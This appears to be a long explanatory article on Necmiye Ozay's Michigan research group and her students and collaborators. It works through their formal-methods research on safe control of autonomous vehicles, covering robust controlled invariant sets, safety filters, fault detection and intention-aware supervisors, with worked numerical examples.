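# Necmiye Ozay's students and collaborators, and their influence on safe autonomy research

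## Ozay's group at Michigan and the ideas its members share

Necmiye Ozay is a control theorist at the University of Michigan. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a machine by measuring what it does and correcting its commands. Ozay studies how to prove, before a car or drone moves, that its controller will keep it out of danger. She received her doctorate from Northeastern University in 2010, was a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) until 2013 and then joined Michigan, according to the biography accompanying her talk *Formal Methods for Cyber Physical Systems*. The University of Michigan's page *Necmiye Ozay* now lists her as professor of robotics and of electrical and computer engineering.

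Most of the people who trained or worked with Ozay study autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions from sensor readings. Their tools come largely from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. In a survey of these methods for autonomous systems, Ghasemi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2023) name two building blocks, a model of how the system behaves and a specification of what engineers require of it. Ozay's group also draws on control theory to account for continuous quantities, such as speed and distance, and for an environment that can interfere with the system.

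### One car following another

The example of one car following another on a motorway is enough to explain the group's shared ideas. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) works through this example numerically. Its author list largely represents the group: Glen Chou, Yunus Emre Sahin, Liren Yang, Kwesi Rutledge and Ozay at Michigan, with Petter Nilsson, by then at Caltech.

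The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, fixes what happens next. Here there are three: the following car's speed v, the gap h to the car ahead, and the lead car's speed v_L. The control input is the quantity the controller may choose, in this case the net force F at the wheels. The lead car's acceleration a_L is a disturbance, an influence that the controller does not choose and that stays within known bounds. Three equations tie these together:

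m · dv/dt = F − f₀ − f₁v − f₂v²

dh/dt = v_L − v

dv_L/dt = a_L

The equation for v is Newton's law for a car of mass m = 1,462 kg, where the f terms represent friction and air drag. The gap shrinks whenever the following car is faster than the lead car. Chou and colleagues let the lead car brake at up to 0.97 m/s² and accelerate at up to 0.65 m/s². To keep passengers comfortable, they also limit the following car's wheel force, which caps its braking at about 2.9 m/s².

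What must the car do? The relevant international standard for adaptive cruise control requires, in its safety part, that whenever the lead car is close the follower keeps a minimum time gap, which the paper sets at 1.7 seconds. The paper also requires a distance of at least 4 metres. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements of this kind, which concern how a system behaves over time. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators, chiefly □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". In that notation the requirement reads:

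□ (lead car close → (v ≤ h/1.7 and h ≥ 4))

A requirement such as "eventually reach 20 m/s if the road is clear" would use ◇. The formula is more useful than an English sentence because a program can take it as input and it states exactly what "safe" means.

### Synthesis in place of testing

Engineers usually design a controller, test it, and repair it when it fails. Formal methods offer two more systematic ways to test an existing design. Verification uses an algorithm to search for a proof that the design meets its specification, and falsification uses one to search for a run that violates it. Correct-by-construction synthesis needs no initial design. It uses a system model and a specification to compute a controller that provably meets the specification on that model. In *CAREER*, a poster for a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, Ozay drew this procedure as a diagram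 with the specification and system model as inputs and a controller as output. For large systems, she split it into smaller copies, one per subsystem.

The difference matters because test results depend heavily on which scenarios are tested. Chou and colleagues simulated several ordinary cruise controllers. One of the simpler ones broke the safety specification in about one in six runs when the lead car's behaviour wasn't designed to cause trouble. When the lead car braked as hard as its bounds allowed, the same controller broke the specification in every run, mostly by coming closer than 4 metres, and it hit the lead car in 13 to 15 per cent of runs.

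However, as the same paper points out, any controller will sometimes violate the specification "do not crash." If a slow car cuts in right in front of a fast one, no amount of braking will prevent a collision, so the crash is no evidence of how good the controller is. Judging a design fairly, or computing a good one, requires knowing from which situations a crash can be avoided.

### Robust controlled invariant sets

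A car can be safe now but unable to stay safe, so the property worth computing is whether it can stay safe. Suppose the following car is doing 25 m/s, the lead car is doing 5 m/s, and the gap is 42.5 metres. The following car meets its specification because the gap is exactly 1.7 seconds at its current speed. But if the lead car holds steady, the following car needs roughly 65 metres of gap to slow to the lead car's speed without exceeding the comfort limit on braking.

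The object that captures it is the controlled invariant set: a set of states from which some control input can always keep the system inside the set. Control theorists call it robust if this holds for every allowed disturbance. Divide time into short steps and write F(x, u, d) for the state that follows state x under input u and disturbance d (this F is the whole model, no longer the wheel force). With U for the available inputs and D for the allowed disturbances, a set S is a robust controlled invariant set when

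∀x ∈ S, ∃u ∈ U, ∀d ∈ D: F(x, u, d) ∈ S

In words, for every state x in S there is an input u that keeps the next state in S under every allowed disturbance d. The same condition then holds at the next state, so checking a single step is enough to show that the system can stay in S at all future times. To be useful, S must also lie within the states that the specification permits. The state in the example above, driving at 25 m/s behind a car going 5 m/s, satisfies the specification but belongs to no such set.

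The order of "for every" and "there is" matters because the controller chooses u before d arrives, so one input has to work against all disturbances. Liu's Michigan dissertation, *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* (2024), which Ozay supervised, illustrates this with a toy system that has two safe states. From one of them, a single input keeps the system safe under either disturbance. From the other, each disturbance requires a different input, so this state drops out of the set. It would return to the set if the controller knew the disturbance in advance. This advance knowledge is called preview, and it is one of Liu's main subjects.

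This can be thought of as a game between the controller and a hostile environment. Liu explains that a safe controller exists for a given starting state, so that the game can be won from there, if and only if that state lies in the largest robust controlled invariant set within the permitted states, usually called the maximal one. At each moment, the controller can pick any input that keeps the next state inside this set for all d in D. Many inputs often qualify, so the controller can also take comfort or fuel economy into account. The set also makes possible a safety filter, a supervisor that passes on another controller's command when it is safe and replaces it when it is not.

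These ideas did not begin at Michigan. Chou and colleagues describe invariance as widely studied and cite older work for the definition. Liu also argues that several popular approaches to safe control, including control barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, are essentially other ways of representing the same sets. That seems a fair description mathematically, and if it is right, the group's own contribution must lie elsewhere, probably in computation. According to Liu, standard methods for discrete-time systems can barely handle more than five state variables, and a realistic vehicle has more.

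### What the guarantee depends on

A correct-by-construction controller is proved safe for a model. It is also safe on the road if the model, the disturbance bounds, and the specification are all correct. In the car example, each of these three has a weak point.

The model's three equations contain no term for hills or for wet roads on which the tyres cannot deliver the commanded force. The group is open about such simplifications. When Chou and colleagues ran Comma AI's open-source driving software against their equations, they cautioned that the results might not reflect how the software performs in an actual car.

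The bounds look more worrying, because they assume that the lead car never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s². The same paper gives the following car a physical braking limit that works out to nearly 8 m/s². If the lead car can brake that hard in an emergency, its behaviour falls outside D and the proof no longer applies. Widening D would fix this but make S smaller. With both cars at 25 m/s, a lead car able to brake at 8 m/s² and a follower held to its comfort limit, the follower would need a gap of more than 60 metres instead of 42.5, and drivers in the next lane would move into it. Whoever chooses D therefore has to judge which events are worth guarding against, because the mathematics does not determine this.

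A car standing still satisfies the specification's safety formula forever, as long as the car ahead does not reverse. Chou and colleagues deliberately treated only the safety part of the standard, but the example shows how literally a synthesis program implements a specification. The formula also leaves out pedestrians and the car behind.

In her talk, Ozay says that the sensing, learning and decision-making modules in modern vehicles and robots make them better informed but can also be unreliable. She says formal methods "hold the promise" of detecting and possibly eliminating such problems at design time.

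Ozay's students and collaborators have worked on different aspects of these conditions. Nilsson, Yang and Liu mainly computed controllers and invariant sets, taking the conditions as given. Farshad Harirchi, another coauthor of Ozay's, worked on model invalidation, which means proving that observed data could not have come from a given model within its stated error bounds. Sze Zheng Yong estimates the state of systems whose disturbances have known bounds but unknown probabilities. Chou has tried to learn both models and specifications from data, including temporal logic formulas inferred from demonstrations of a task.

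### The people

The evidence is much better for some members than for others. Liu's dissertation lists Ozay as chair of the doctoral committee, and Chou's curriculum vitae, *Glen Chou*, gives dates and advisers for every stage. MIT's profile *Kwesi Rutledge* dates Rutledge's doctorate under Ozay to 2022. For Nilsson and Yang, the evidence is author affiliations. The 2018 paper places Yang at Michigan, and an undated bibliographic listing, *Petter Nilsson*, gives Michigan and Caltech as Nilsson's former employers and Yamaha Motor Corporation as the latest. These affiliations reliably show where the two worked, but they are weak evidence of who supervised them. Harirchi's topics come from the paper titles in Exaly's *Farshad Harirchi* (2024), and those of Sahin and Zhe Du come from the joint papers that Liu lists in *Publications*.

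| Person | Role in the group | Years | Co-adviser | Main topic | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petter Nilsson | Researcher at Michigan | Before mid-2018 | | Synthesis from temporal logic; large collections of similar systems | Caltech; Yamaha Motor Corporation, USA |
| Liren Yang | Researcher at Michigan | There in 2018 | | Invariant sets, including for systems with delays | Huazhong University of Science and Technology (by 2024) |
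| Zexiang Liu | Doctoral student | Doctorate 2024 | | Invariant sets for large systems; preview | |
| Farshad Harirchi | Coauthor | | | Model invalidation; fault detection | |
| Sze Zheng Yong | Postdoctoral researcher | 2016 or later | | Estimation and control with bounded uncertainty | Arizona State University; Northeastern University (since 2022) |
| Glen Chou | Doctoral student | 2017–2022 | Dmitry Berenson | Learning constraints and dynamics from data | MIT (2022–2024); Georgia Tech (since November 2024) |
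| Kwesi Rutledge | Doctoral student | Doctorate 2022 | | Formal methods; adaptive control | MIT |
| Yunus Emre Sahin | Researcher at Michigan | There in 2018 | | Supervisors that account for other drivers' intentions | |
| Zhe Du | Coauthor | Joint paper 2022 | | How much data it takes to identify a system | |

Liu's acknowledgements also mention Ruya Karagulle as a colleague at Michigan, and refer to Sahin and Du as holders of doctorates.

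Ozay does not deserve all the credit for training these researchers, as is clear in two cases. According to Arizona State University's page *Sze Zheng Yong*, Yong earned his doctorate at MIT in 2016 and was a postdoctoral associate there under Emilio Frazzoli before he joined Ozay. He is now an associate professor at Northeastern University, whose page *Sze Zheng Yong* lists among his selected publications a 2016 survey of motion planning for self-driving cars, written with Frazzoli. His interest in autonomous vehicles therefore very probably predates his time at Michigan.

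Ozay and the Michigan roboticist Dmitry Berenson co-advised Chou's doctorate, and both are coauthors of most of Chou's papers on learning from demonstrations. Chou had earlier done undergraduate research at Berkeley under Claire Tomlin, including a joint paper on collision avoidance among several vehicles, and after Michigan spent two years at MIT with the roboticist Russ Tedrake. Chou's laboratory at Georgia Tech now works on safety guarantees for learned robot controllers, an interest that could have come from any of these four mentors.

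## Computing controllers that keep a system safe: Nilsson, Yang and Liu

The standard algorithm for computing the maximal robust controlled invariant set starts with the whole safe set and removes states in rounds. A state stays only if some input keeps the next state inside the current set under every allowed disturbance. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the maximal one. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Invariant Sets*, trace this method to a 1972 paper by Dimitri Bertsekas. The method may never stop, and it becomes much slower as the number of state variables grows. Nilsson, Yang and Liu spent much of their time at Michigan finding ways around these problems.

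### The shrinking iteration

One example is a system with a single state variable, x⁺ = 2x + u + d, where x⁺ is the next state, u is the input and d is the disturbance. When u and d are zero, the state doubles at every step. The bounds are |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.2, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.

Suppose the current set is |x| ≤ c. For a large positive x, the best input is u = −1 and the worst disturbance is d = 0.2, so x stays in the set only if 2x − 0.8 ≤ c, or x ≤ (c + 0.8)/2. The same limit applies on the negative side. Starting from c = 1, the bound shrinks to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. After k rounds it is 0.8 + 0.2/2ᵏ, which tends to 0.8 but never reaches it, so every round removes some points and the stopping rule never applies.

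Stopping early doesn't work either. From x = 0.825, the worst disturbance pushes the state to 0.85, 0.9, 1.0 and then 1.2, even though the controller applies its strongest input throughout.

A safer procedure grows a small invariant set outwards. In the example, |x| ≤ 0.2 is invariant because the input can cancel 2x and leave only the disturbance. Repeatedly adding the states that can reach the current set in one step raises the bound to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725. Each of these sets is invariant, so an engineer can stop after any round and use the current set. Liu and Ozay (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* that for linear systems the growing sets approach the maximal one exponentially fast if the starting set lies strictly inside one of the later sets. A linear program can check this condition. If it fails, growth can stall. For x⁺ = 0.5x + u + d with |u|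 ≤ 0.1 and |d| ≤ 0.3, all of |x| ≤ 1 is invariant, but a starting set of |x| ≤ 0.4 never expands, while |x| ≤ 0.41 eventually grows to fill |x| ≤ 1.

Even when the set is grown outwards, the computation gets much larger as state variables are added. With one variable, a set can be stored as a pair of numbers. With more, programs usually store it as a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities. To find the states for which a suitable input exists, the program builds a polytope in the combined space of states and inputs and projects it onto the states. The projection can have far more faces than the original, and the next round starts with all of them. Grids also grow quickly. At 100 cells per variable, three variables need a million cells and five need ten billion. When Anevlavis and colleagues ran a standard toolbox on systems with seven or more state variables, it hadn't finished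 after several hours.

### Cruise control by two methods

The car-following model has only three state variables, so the full computation is feasible. Carmakers buy driver-assistance functions from different suppliers and must make sure the functions work together safely. This problem motivated *Preliminary results on correct-by-construction control software synthesis for adaptive cruise control* (2014), by Nilsson, Ozay and eight coauthors, which treated the special case of a lead car at constant speed. In the follow-up, *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016), Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues used a fuller model in which the lead car speeds up and brakes. Chou and colleagues later used this model.

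The team derived its specification from the published standards and wrote it in linear temporal logic. Cruise control has two modes. When no lead car is close, the controller should bring the car to the driver's desired speed. When the gap to a lead car is smaller than the desired speed times the desired time gap, that car counts as close, and the controller should keep at least the minimum time gap.

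Both papers compare two synthesis methods. One computes directly with sets of speeds and gaps, as in the iteration above. The other first replaces the continuous model with a finite one. It divides the state space into cells and lists, for each cell and input, every cell the car might enter next. The shrinking iteration always stops on a finite model because there are finitely many cells to remove, but the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of variables.

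The 2014 team ran its controllers in Simulink and then in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator, on a model with 16 degrees of freedom. The 2016 tests also used CarSim. CarSim is a harder test than simulating the equations used to synthesize the controllers, though it is still a simulation. In related work supervised by Aaron Ames, a coauthor of both papers, controllers based on finite models ran in real time on scale-model cars.

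### Splitting a large system

Larger systems were the subject of Nilsson's 2017 Michigan dissertation, *Correct-by-Construction Control Synthesis for High-Dimensional Systems*. One approach is to give each part of a system its own invariant set. Nilsson and Ozay (2015), in *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design*, require of each subsystem i that

∀xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ, ∃uᵢ ∈ Uᵢ, ∀xⱼ ∈ Xⱼ, ∀dᵢ ∈ Dᵢ: xᵢ⁺ ∈ Xᵢ

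Each subsystem's controller treats its neighbours' states as an extra disturbance, on the assumption that the neighbours stay inside their own sets. Two copies of the running example can be coupled so that each receives 0.1 times the other's state. If both stay within |x| ≤ c, the total disturbance on each is at most 0.2 + 0.1c, and the largest c that works is 0.8/1.1, about 0.73. These sets exclude some states that could be kept safe. For example, two controllers pushing inwards could keep the pair (0.8, −0.8) safe, because the coupling helps there.

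The size of each set depends on the others, which makes the usual iteration awkward. Nilsson and Ozay instead fix the general shape of the sets, allow only linear feedback, and solve for all the sets together by convex optimisation. The computation took 28 seconds for five pendulums joined by springs and dampers, a system with ten state variables. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may find nothing even when suitable sets exist.

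Another example is a drone tethered to a ground vehicle, where each must repeatedly visit two regions. Nilsson and Ozay computed the two invariant sets in 1.7 seconds and designed a separate controller inside each. They then gave the drone a new task and redesigned only its controller. Larger invariant sets are usually better, but here they would have made the tasks impossible, because each vehicle would have had to reserve more of its control effort for countering the other.

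Nilsson and Ozay also studied large groups of identical systems under counting constraints, which limit how many may be in a given mode at once. For example, the operator of a power grid with thousands of air conditioners cares how many are running, not which ones. As long as the units are nearly interchangeable, the controller can track how many are in each cell of a finite model instead of tracking each unit's state, so the size of the problem doesn't depend on the number of units.

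### Removing the delay, and then the iteration

Yang and Liu worked with Ozay on systems whose inputs take effect late. The obvious approach stores every pending input as an extra state variable, so a delay of 100 steps adds at least 100 variables. The running example shows a better way. With a delay of one step, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t−1) + d(t). Define the prediction p(t) = 2x(t) + u(t−1), which is the next state if no disturbance arrives. Substituting gives

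p(t+1) = 2p(t) + u(t) + 2d(t)

This system has one variable and no delay, but its disturbance is twice as large. Its maximal invariant set is |p| ≤ 0.6. With two steps of delay, the disturbance is four times as large and the bound falls to 0.2. With three steps, no safe set exists. The same substitution works for any linear system with a fixed, known delay, and the prediction always has as many variables as the original state. This makes it possible to compute safe sets for delays of hundreds of steps, provided that the system doesn't amplify disturbances as fast as this one does. The controller must also check that the inputs already sent keep the system safe until the new one takes effect.

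Anevlavis and colleagues, a team from Michigan and the University of California, Los Angeles, remove the iteration. They first apply feedback that removes the effect of the system's initial state after a few steps, then consider only input plans that eventually repeat. These two choices reduce infinitely many safety conditions, one for each future time, to a finite list that a program can write down immediately.

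In the running example, setting u = −2x + v gives x⁺ = v + d. If v stays constant, the limit on u requires |v + 2d| ≤ 1 for every d from the second step on, so |v| ≤ 0.6. At the first step, it requires |v − 2x| ≤ 1. A v that meets both conditions exists exactly when |x| ≤ 0.8. The closed form computes this set of states in one step, while the shrinking iteration gets closer to it without ever reaching it.

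The result describes the safe states implicitly, as a set of pairs of a state and an input plan. Computing the safe states explicitly would again require a computationally demanding projection, but a safety filter can skip that step. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe input closest to another controller's output. The filter doesn't have to follow the repeating plan, which is only needed to prove that the state is safe.

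Anevlavis and colleagues computed implicit sets for systems with 200 state variables in under half a second when there were no disturbances, but went up to only about 20 variables when there were. In tests with up to six variables, where they could compare their sets with the maximal set, theirs filled at least 91 per cent of its volume at moderate disturbance levels, and usually over 98. But a plan fixed in advance can't react to disturbances, so the sets can shrink sharply as disturbances grow. In one four-variable test, raising the disturbance bound from 0.25 to 0.30 cut the share of the maximal set's volume from 91.8 to 10.5 per cent. At 0.35 the method found no safe set, although one still existed. The method also requires linear dynamics and polytopes.

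The team used the sets it computed to steer a small Crazyflie drone around obstacles. In a second test, a simulated ground robot mapped its surroundings as it drove, and the program recomputed the set at every step. The robot stayed safe, but each update took 2.87 seconds on average, while the controller was meant to act every 0.1 seconds.

### What the controller can observe

All of this assumes that the controller measures the state exactly. Yang and Ozay also worked on safety with imperfect state information. In the running example, the whole set |x| ≤ 0.8 remains safe if the sensor is accurate to within 0.3, but no part of it is safe if the error can reach 0.31. A reading of zero then leaves a range of possible states 0.62 wide. In one step that range doubles and the disturbance adds 0.4, making it 1.64 wide, which is wider than the safe set's 1.6.

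Liu's work on preview concerns the opposite case, in which the controller learns of a disturbance before it acts. Comma AI's lane-keeping software, for instance, detects the shape of the road for the next 50 metres, and a curve acts as a disturbance to lane keeping. In the running example, the controller normally cannot keep x = 1.0 safe, since d = 0.2 would push it to 1.2 even with the strongest input. But if the controller learns that d = −0.2 before it chooses u, it can choose u = −1, which leads to 0.8, and the state is safe. The limit on x is 0.9 if d = 0, and if d = 0.2 it is 0.8, the same as without preview. The maximum shift in the limit halves with each further step of preview, so looking further ahead soon adds little. Preview can also offset delay, and a preview as long as the delay restores the original limit of 0.8.

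A standard safety filter cannot choose an input when the state is already outside the maximal set, perhaps because a gust exceeded the assumed bounds, since no input qualifies. Liu's opportunistic safety control lowers the assumed disturbance bound as little as possible and chooses an input that is safe under the new bound. If disturbances satisfy |d| ≤ δ, the maximal set in the example is |x| ≤ 1 − δ. At x = 0.9, the controller can guarantee safety against disturbances up to 0.1 by choosing u = −1. If d is zero, the state returns to 0.8 and the full guarantee applies again. If d = 0.2, the state reaches 1.0 and the controller can no longer tolerate any adverse disturbance. Treating δ as an additional state variable that never changes lets one computation cover every case. The guarantee is weaker than the original, but it seems much better than leaving the controller's behaviour undefined.

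### Invariant sets as a source of hard tests

In a 2018 study, Chou and colleagues used invariant sets to test controllers that engineers had designed in other ways. A state on the boundary of the set is a good starting point for a test, because avoiding a violation from there is difficult but possible. They chose the lead car's behavior by solving a dual game, which swaps the players so that the disturbance is chosen to force the system out of the safe set and the control input is chosen to keep it in. They also tried a lead car that brakes as hard as its bounds allow and one that accelerates to the desired speed.

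Chou and colleagues tested nine cruise controllers of standard types. Under maximum braking, the six simpler ones broke the specification in every run. The other three were model predictive controllers, which repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The one that planned 2 steps ahead also failed every time, while those that planned 8 and 20 steps ahead failed in 23 to 29 per cent of runs. The team hadn't tuned any of the controllers properly, so the failure rates show what the tests can expose but are weak evidence about good commercial products.

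Starting well inside the invariant set sometimes made things worse, because a controller with more room ahead accelerated the car towards its desired speed, and the car was then travelling fast when it caught up with the slow lead car.

Comma AI's cruise control never crashed in these simulations, but it broke the specification in up to 56 per cent of runs by following too closely. Its lane-keeping software left the lane in every run on the most difficult roads. After the researchers changed one equation in its vehicle model to one that suited their simulation better, the share of runs in which it left the lane fell below 4 per cent.

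For comparison, they ran S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, 100 times against Comma AI's cruise control. It found violations in 68 runs, but only 51 began inside the invariant set. In the other 17, it may be that no controller could have prevented the violation. I think this is the best argument for the method, although it works only for safety requirements and only where someone can compute a good invariant set.

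The same sets can also correct the faults they reveal. When Chou and colleagues used them as a safety filter for Comma AI's software, the simulated car stayed within its limits in the cases they show. At Caltech, Nilsson continued to work on safety filters with Ames. One design from this work avoids computing a large set in advance. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and accepts the current state if the manoeuvre would bring the system safely into a small invariant set. Liu and Ozay point out that such filters implicitly construct the growing sets described earlier. Nilsson brought experience with invariant sets to Caltech, but Ames had worked on the cruise-control project from the start, so the influence probably went both ways.

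### Faster computation elsewhere

The shrinking iteration has since become much faster for some systems. In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) use the fact that some states are better than others in every respect. In car following, a larger gap, a lower speed or a faster lead car never makes a state less safe. The program therefore needs to store only the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds. It finds each gap by binary search, and a graphics card can process all the pairs at once.

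On three-variable problems, Sonmez and colleagues handled a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds and 10¹⁴ cells in at most 70 seconds. A five-variable cruise-control model with 10¹¹ cells took about 5 seconds. These figures can't be compared directly with the 200 variables of Anevlavis and colleagues, whose systems were linear and free of disturbances. Sonmez and colleagues handle nonlinear dynamics and uncertain parameters, but in few dimensions and only where such an ordering exists. They also recomputed sets for a simulated left turn across traffic in under 0.1 seconds. The controller in that demonstration only penalises leaving the safe set, so it has no formal guarantee.

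This work shows little sign of building on the Michigan group's, and its reference list contains nothing by Ozay, Nilsson, Yang or Liu. It does draw on Saoud and Arcak (2023), *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, which cites the 2014 cruise-control paper as an example of an application. Saoud and Arcak also cite Anevlavis and colleagues, but list their method among iterative algorithms, although its main purpose is to avoid iteration. The left-turn problem comes from a 2021 paper whose first author, S. W. Smith, may be the person of the same name who wrote a 2016 paper on vehicle safety with Nilsson and Ozay.

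## Working with models that may be wrong or learned from data: Harirchi, Yong and Chou

A controller with a safety proof can still fail if its model is wrong. A valve may stick, another driver may behave unexpectedly, or engineers may have no reliable equations. Farshad Harirchi, Sze Zheng Yong and Glen Chou each worked on a version of this problem. Harirchi and Yong mainly used set-membership methods, which track every value consistent with the data and the error bounds instead of assigning probabilities. Chou began with similar reasoning but has increasingly used statistical guarantees.

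### Detecting a fault with certainty

Model invalidation aims to prove a model wrong using data, since data can't prove it right. Control engineers first used it to decide whether to trust a model before designing a controller with it. Ozay's publications page lists work on the method from as early as 2006, four years before her doctorate. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) uses the method to detect faults.

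Take a healthy system and a faulty one, each with a single state that a sensor reads exactly:

healthy: x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w

faulty: x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w

The disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1. If x = 0.4 and u = 0, the next state is between 0.1 and 0.3 under the healthy model and between 0.26 and 0.46 under the faulty one. A reading of 0.2 rules out the faulty model, and a reading of 0.4 rules out the healthy one. A reading of 0.28 is consistent with both, so one sample may not be enough to tell which model is correct.

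For larger systems, Harirchi and Ozay pose the same test as a feasibility problem. A solver looks for a sequence of states and noise values, within their bounds, that satisfies the model's equations and reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs. If none exists, the model is invalid. Many systems switch between modes, such as pump on and pump off, and the detector may not know which one is active. The problem then includes a yes-or-no variable for each mode at each time step and requires exactly one "yes" per step, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program. The detector cannot raise a false alarm if the healthy model and its bounds are correct, because the true states and noise always solve the problem.

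The problem grows with every new sample, so a detector can't keep checking the whole history. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no record of T samples could have come from both the healthy and the faulty model. Checking only the latest T samples is then enough to catch a permanent fault within T samples of its start. To find T, the engineer uses a second program to search for a record that both models could produce, and lengthens the record until none exists.

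This search may never end. In the example, both systems can stay at x = 0 forever if u = 0, so no number of samples guarantees detection. For two models with n state variables and no switching, inputs or noise, Harirchi and Ozay prove that if 2n + 1 samples don't guarantee detection, no larger number will.

In their main example, two pumps heat a simulated four-room building by sending water through concrete slabs. The second pump's valve sticks halfway, which is hard to notice because the temperatures can stay within their usual range. With a sample every five minutes, the fault is 8-detectable, so the detector needs at most 40 minutes to find it. In the simulation, the fault began at sample 51 and the alarm came at sample 53. Finding T took 37 seconds, compared with nearly three hours for the group's previous method.

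The same analysis helps an engineer choose sensors. With noise and only the four room temperatures, T exceeds 100, which is more than eight hours. Measuring the slabs as well brings it down to 6. (The main analysis gives 8 for what seems to be the same set-up, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

A valve that closes properly but opens only halfway causes no symptoms while its pump is off. Harirchi and Ozay therefore guarantee detection within eight samples, as before, but only counting from a moment when the pump is running. The guarantee also covers only modelled faults. The detector may miss others, though any alarm they trigger would be genuine.

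### Choosing inputs that tell models apart

A controller can choose inputs that help tell the models apart. In the example, the two predictions differ by 0.4x and each can be off by 0.1, so a single sample is certain to decide between them only when |x| exceeds 0.5. Applying u = 0.5 at x = 0.4 moves the next state to at least 0.6 under either model. If that sample doesn't decide between them, the next predictions differ by at least 0.24, whatever known input comes next, so two samples are always enough.

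Large inputs use more fuel and reduce comfort. In *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017) therefore look for the smallest input that guarantees a decision. In the example, any input above 0.24 works, because every reading that fits both models then lies above 0.5. An older, more conservative formulation requires one sample, fixed in advance, to separate the models in every case, which takes an input above 0.29. Ding and colleagues let the deciding sample depend on how the disturbances turn out, which allows smaller inputs but makes the optimisation problem harder.

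They applied this to driving, with one model for each intention another driver might have. At an intersection, an inattentive driver keeps a roughly constant speed, a cautious driver brakes to a stop, and a malicious driver matches the controlled car's movement to cause a collision. The controlled car observes only the other car's speed. It follows a precomputed sequence of accelerations chosen so that the other car's speeds under any two intentions differ by at least 0.25 m/s at some point. Model invalidation then identifies the intention.

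At the intersection, the new method needed about a quarter as much total braking and acceleration as the conservative one, but took 25 seconds to compute instead of 3. When the goal was to save fuel, it took more than 5,000 seconds. In a lane-change test, the conservative method made the car move towards the other lane at its maximum sideways speed the whole time, which Ding and colleagues call dangerous.

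The version of this study published in 2018 contains an error, which is noted on Ozay's publications page. Qiang Shen of Arizona State University found that one of the constraints was incomplete. The corrected version on arXiv updates the simulations and adds the assumption that the limits the other driver must respect don't depend on the controlled car's inputs. The evidence still comes from simulated drivers whose behaviour the researchers wrote themselves.

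Chipade, Shen and colleagues, in *Safe Autonomous Overtaking with Intention Estimation* (2019), used similar tests in a simulated overtaking controller that must also handle an oncoming car. But testing other drivers can create danger. The supervisor in *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications* (2019), by Sahin, Liu and colleagues, only observes them. It starts with a conservative invariant set that allows for the lead car changing speed arbitrarily fast between standstill and 33.5 m/s. It also stores two larger sets, one for a cautious driver and one for an aggressive driver. When the observed motion rules out one intention, the supervisor switches to the set for the other. The switch is safe because both larger sets contain the conservative one.

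The researchers recorded a person overtaking in a driving simulator and compared the person's inputs with what the supervisor would allow. Knowing the lead driver's intention substantially reduced how often the supervisor would have had to override the person. The proof assumes that the lead driver's intention is on the list and stays the same while the cars are within 60 metres of each other. The estimator also never restores an intention it has ruled out, so if a lead driver who fits neither model first does something that rules out "cautious", the supervisor treats that driver as aggressive from then on. The supervisor can't always fall back on the conservative set, because the car may have left it by then.

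### Yong's later work: models learned from bounded data

Yong, at Arizona State and later Northeastern, has worked on systems that have no model written down in advance. Suppose x⁺ = ax + u + w, where a is unknown and |w| ≤ 0.1. If the state goes from 1 to 0.62 with u = 0, then a lies between 0.52 and 0.72. If it later goes from 2 to 1.1, again with u = 0, then a also lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which leaves 0.52 to 0.6. Narrowing the range this way is called set-membership learning. If a further observation left no possible value of a, it would invalidate the whole family of models, as in Harirchi's work.

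The controller then has to be safe for every remaining value of a. To bring the state from 2 down to at most 1 in one step, it needs u ≤ −0.54 after the first observation and u ≤ −0.3 after both. If a were known to be 0.55, u ≤ −0.2 would be enough. Better data therefore allow a less conservative controller without weakening the guarantee, as long as the noise bound is right.

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2023) apply this idea to control barrier functions, according to a summary of Yong's federally funded project. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must choose inputs for which

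dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The value of h may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so the state doesn't cross the edge. If the system follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and both f and g are unknown, the inequality must hold for every f and g that fit the data. The 2026 survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* lists several other groups that derive worst-case guarantees from data, so Yong is not alone in this.

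A limited-preview control barrier function also depends on a short-term forecast of the disturbance, such as the curve of the next stretch of road. Beyond that horizon, the controller must assume the worst-case disturbance. Tarun Pati and colleagues, including Yong, construct such functions for systems with delayed inputs in *Control Barrier Functions for Linear Continuous-Time Input-Delay Systems* (2024). They first replace the delayed system with one that predicts its future state, as Yang and Liu did. In a later application meant to prevent ankle sprains, the forecast comes from a learned model of how the ankle moves. That model is probabilistic, so the safety guarantee is probabilistic too, unless the movement can be bounded with certainty.

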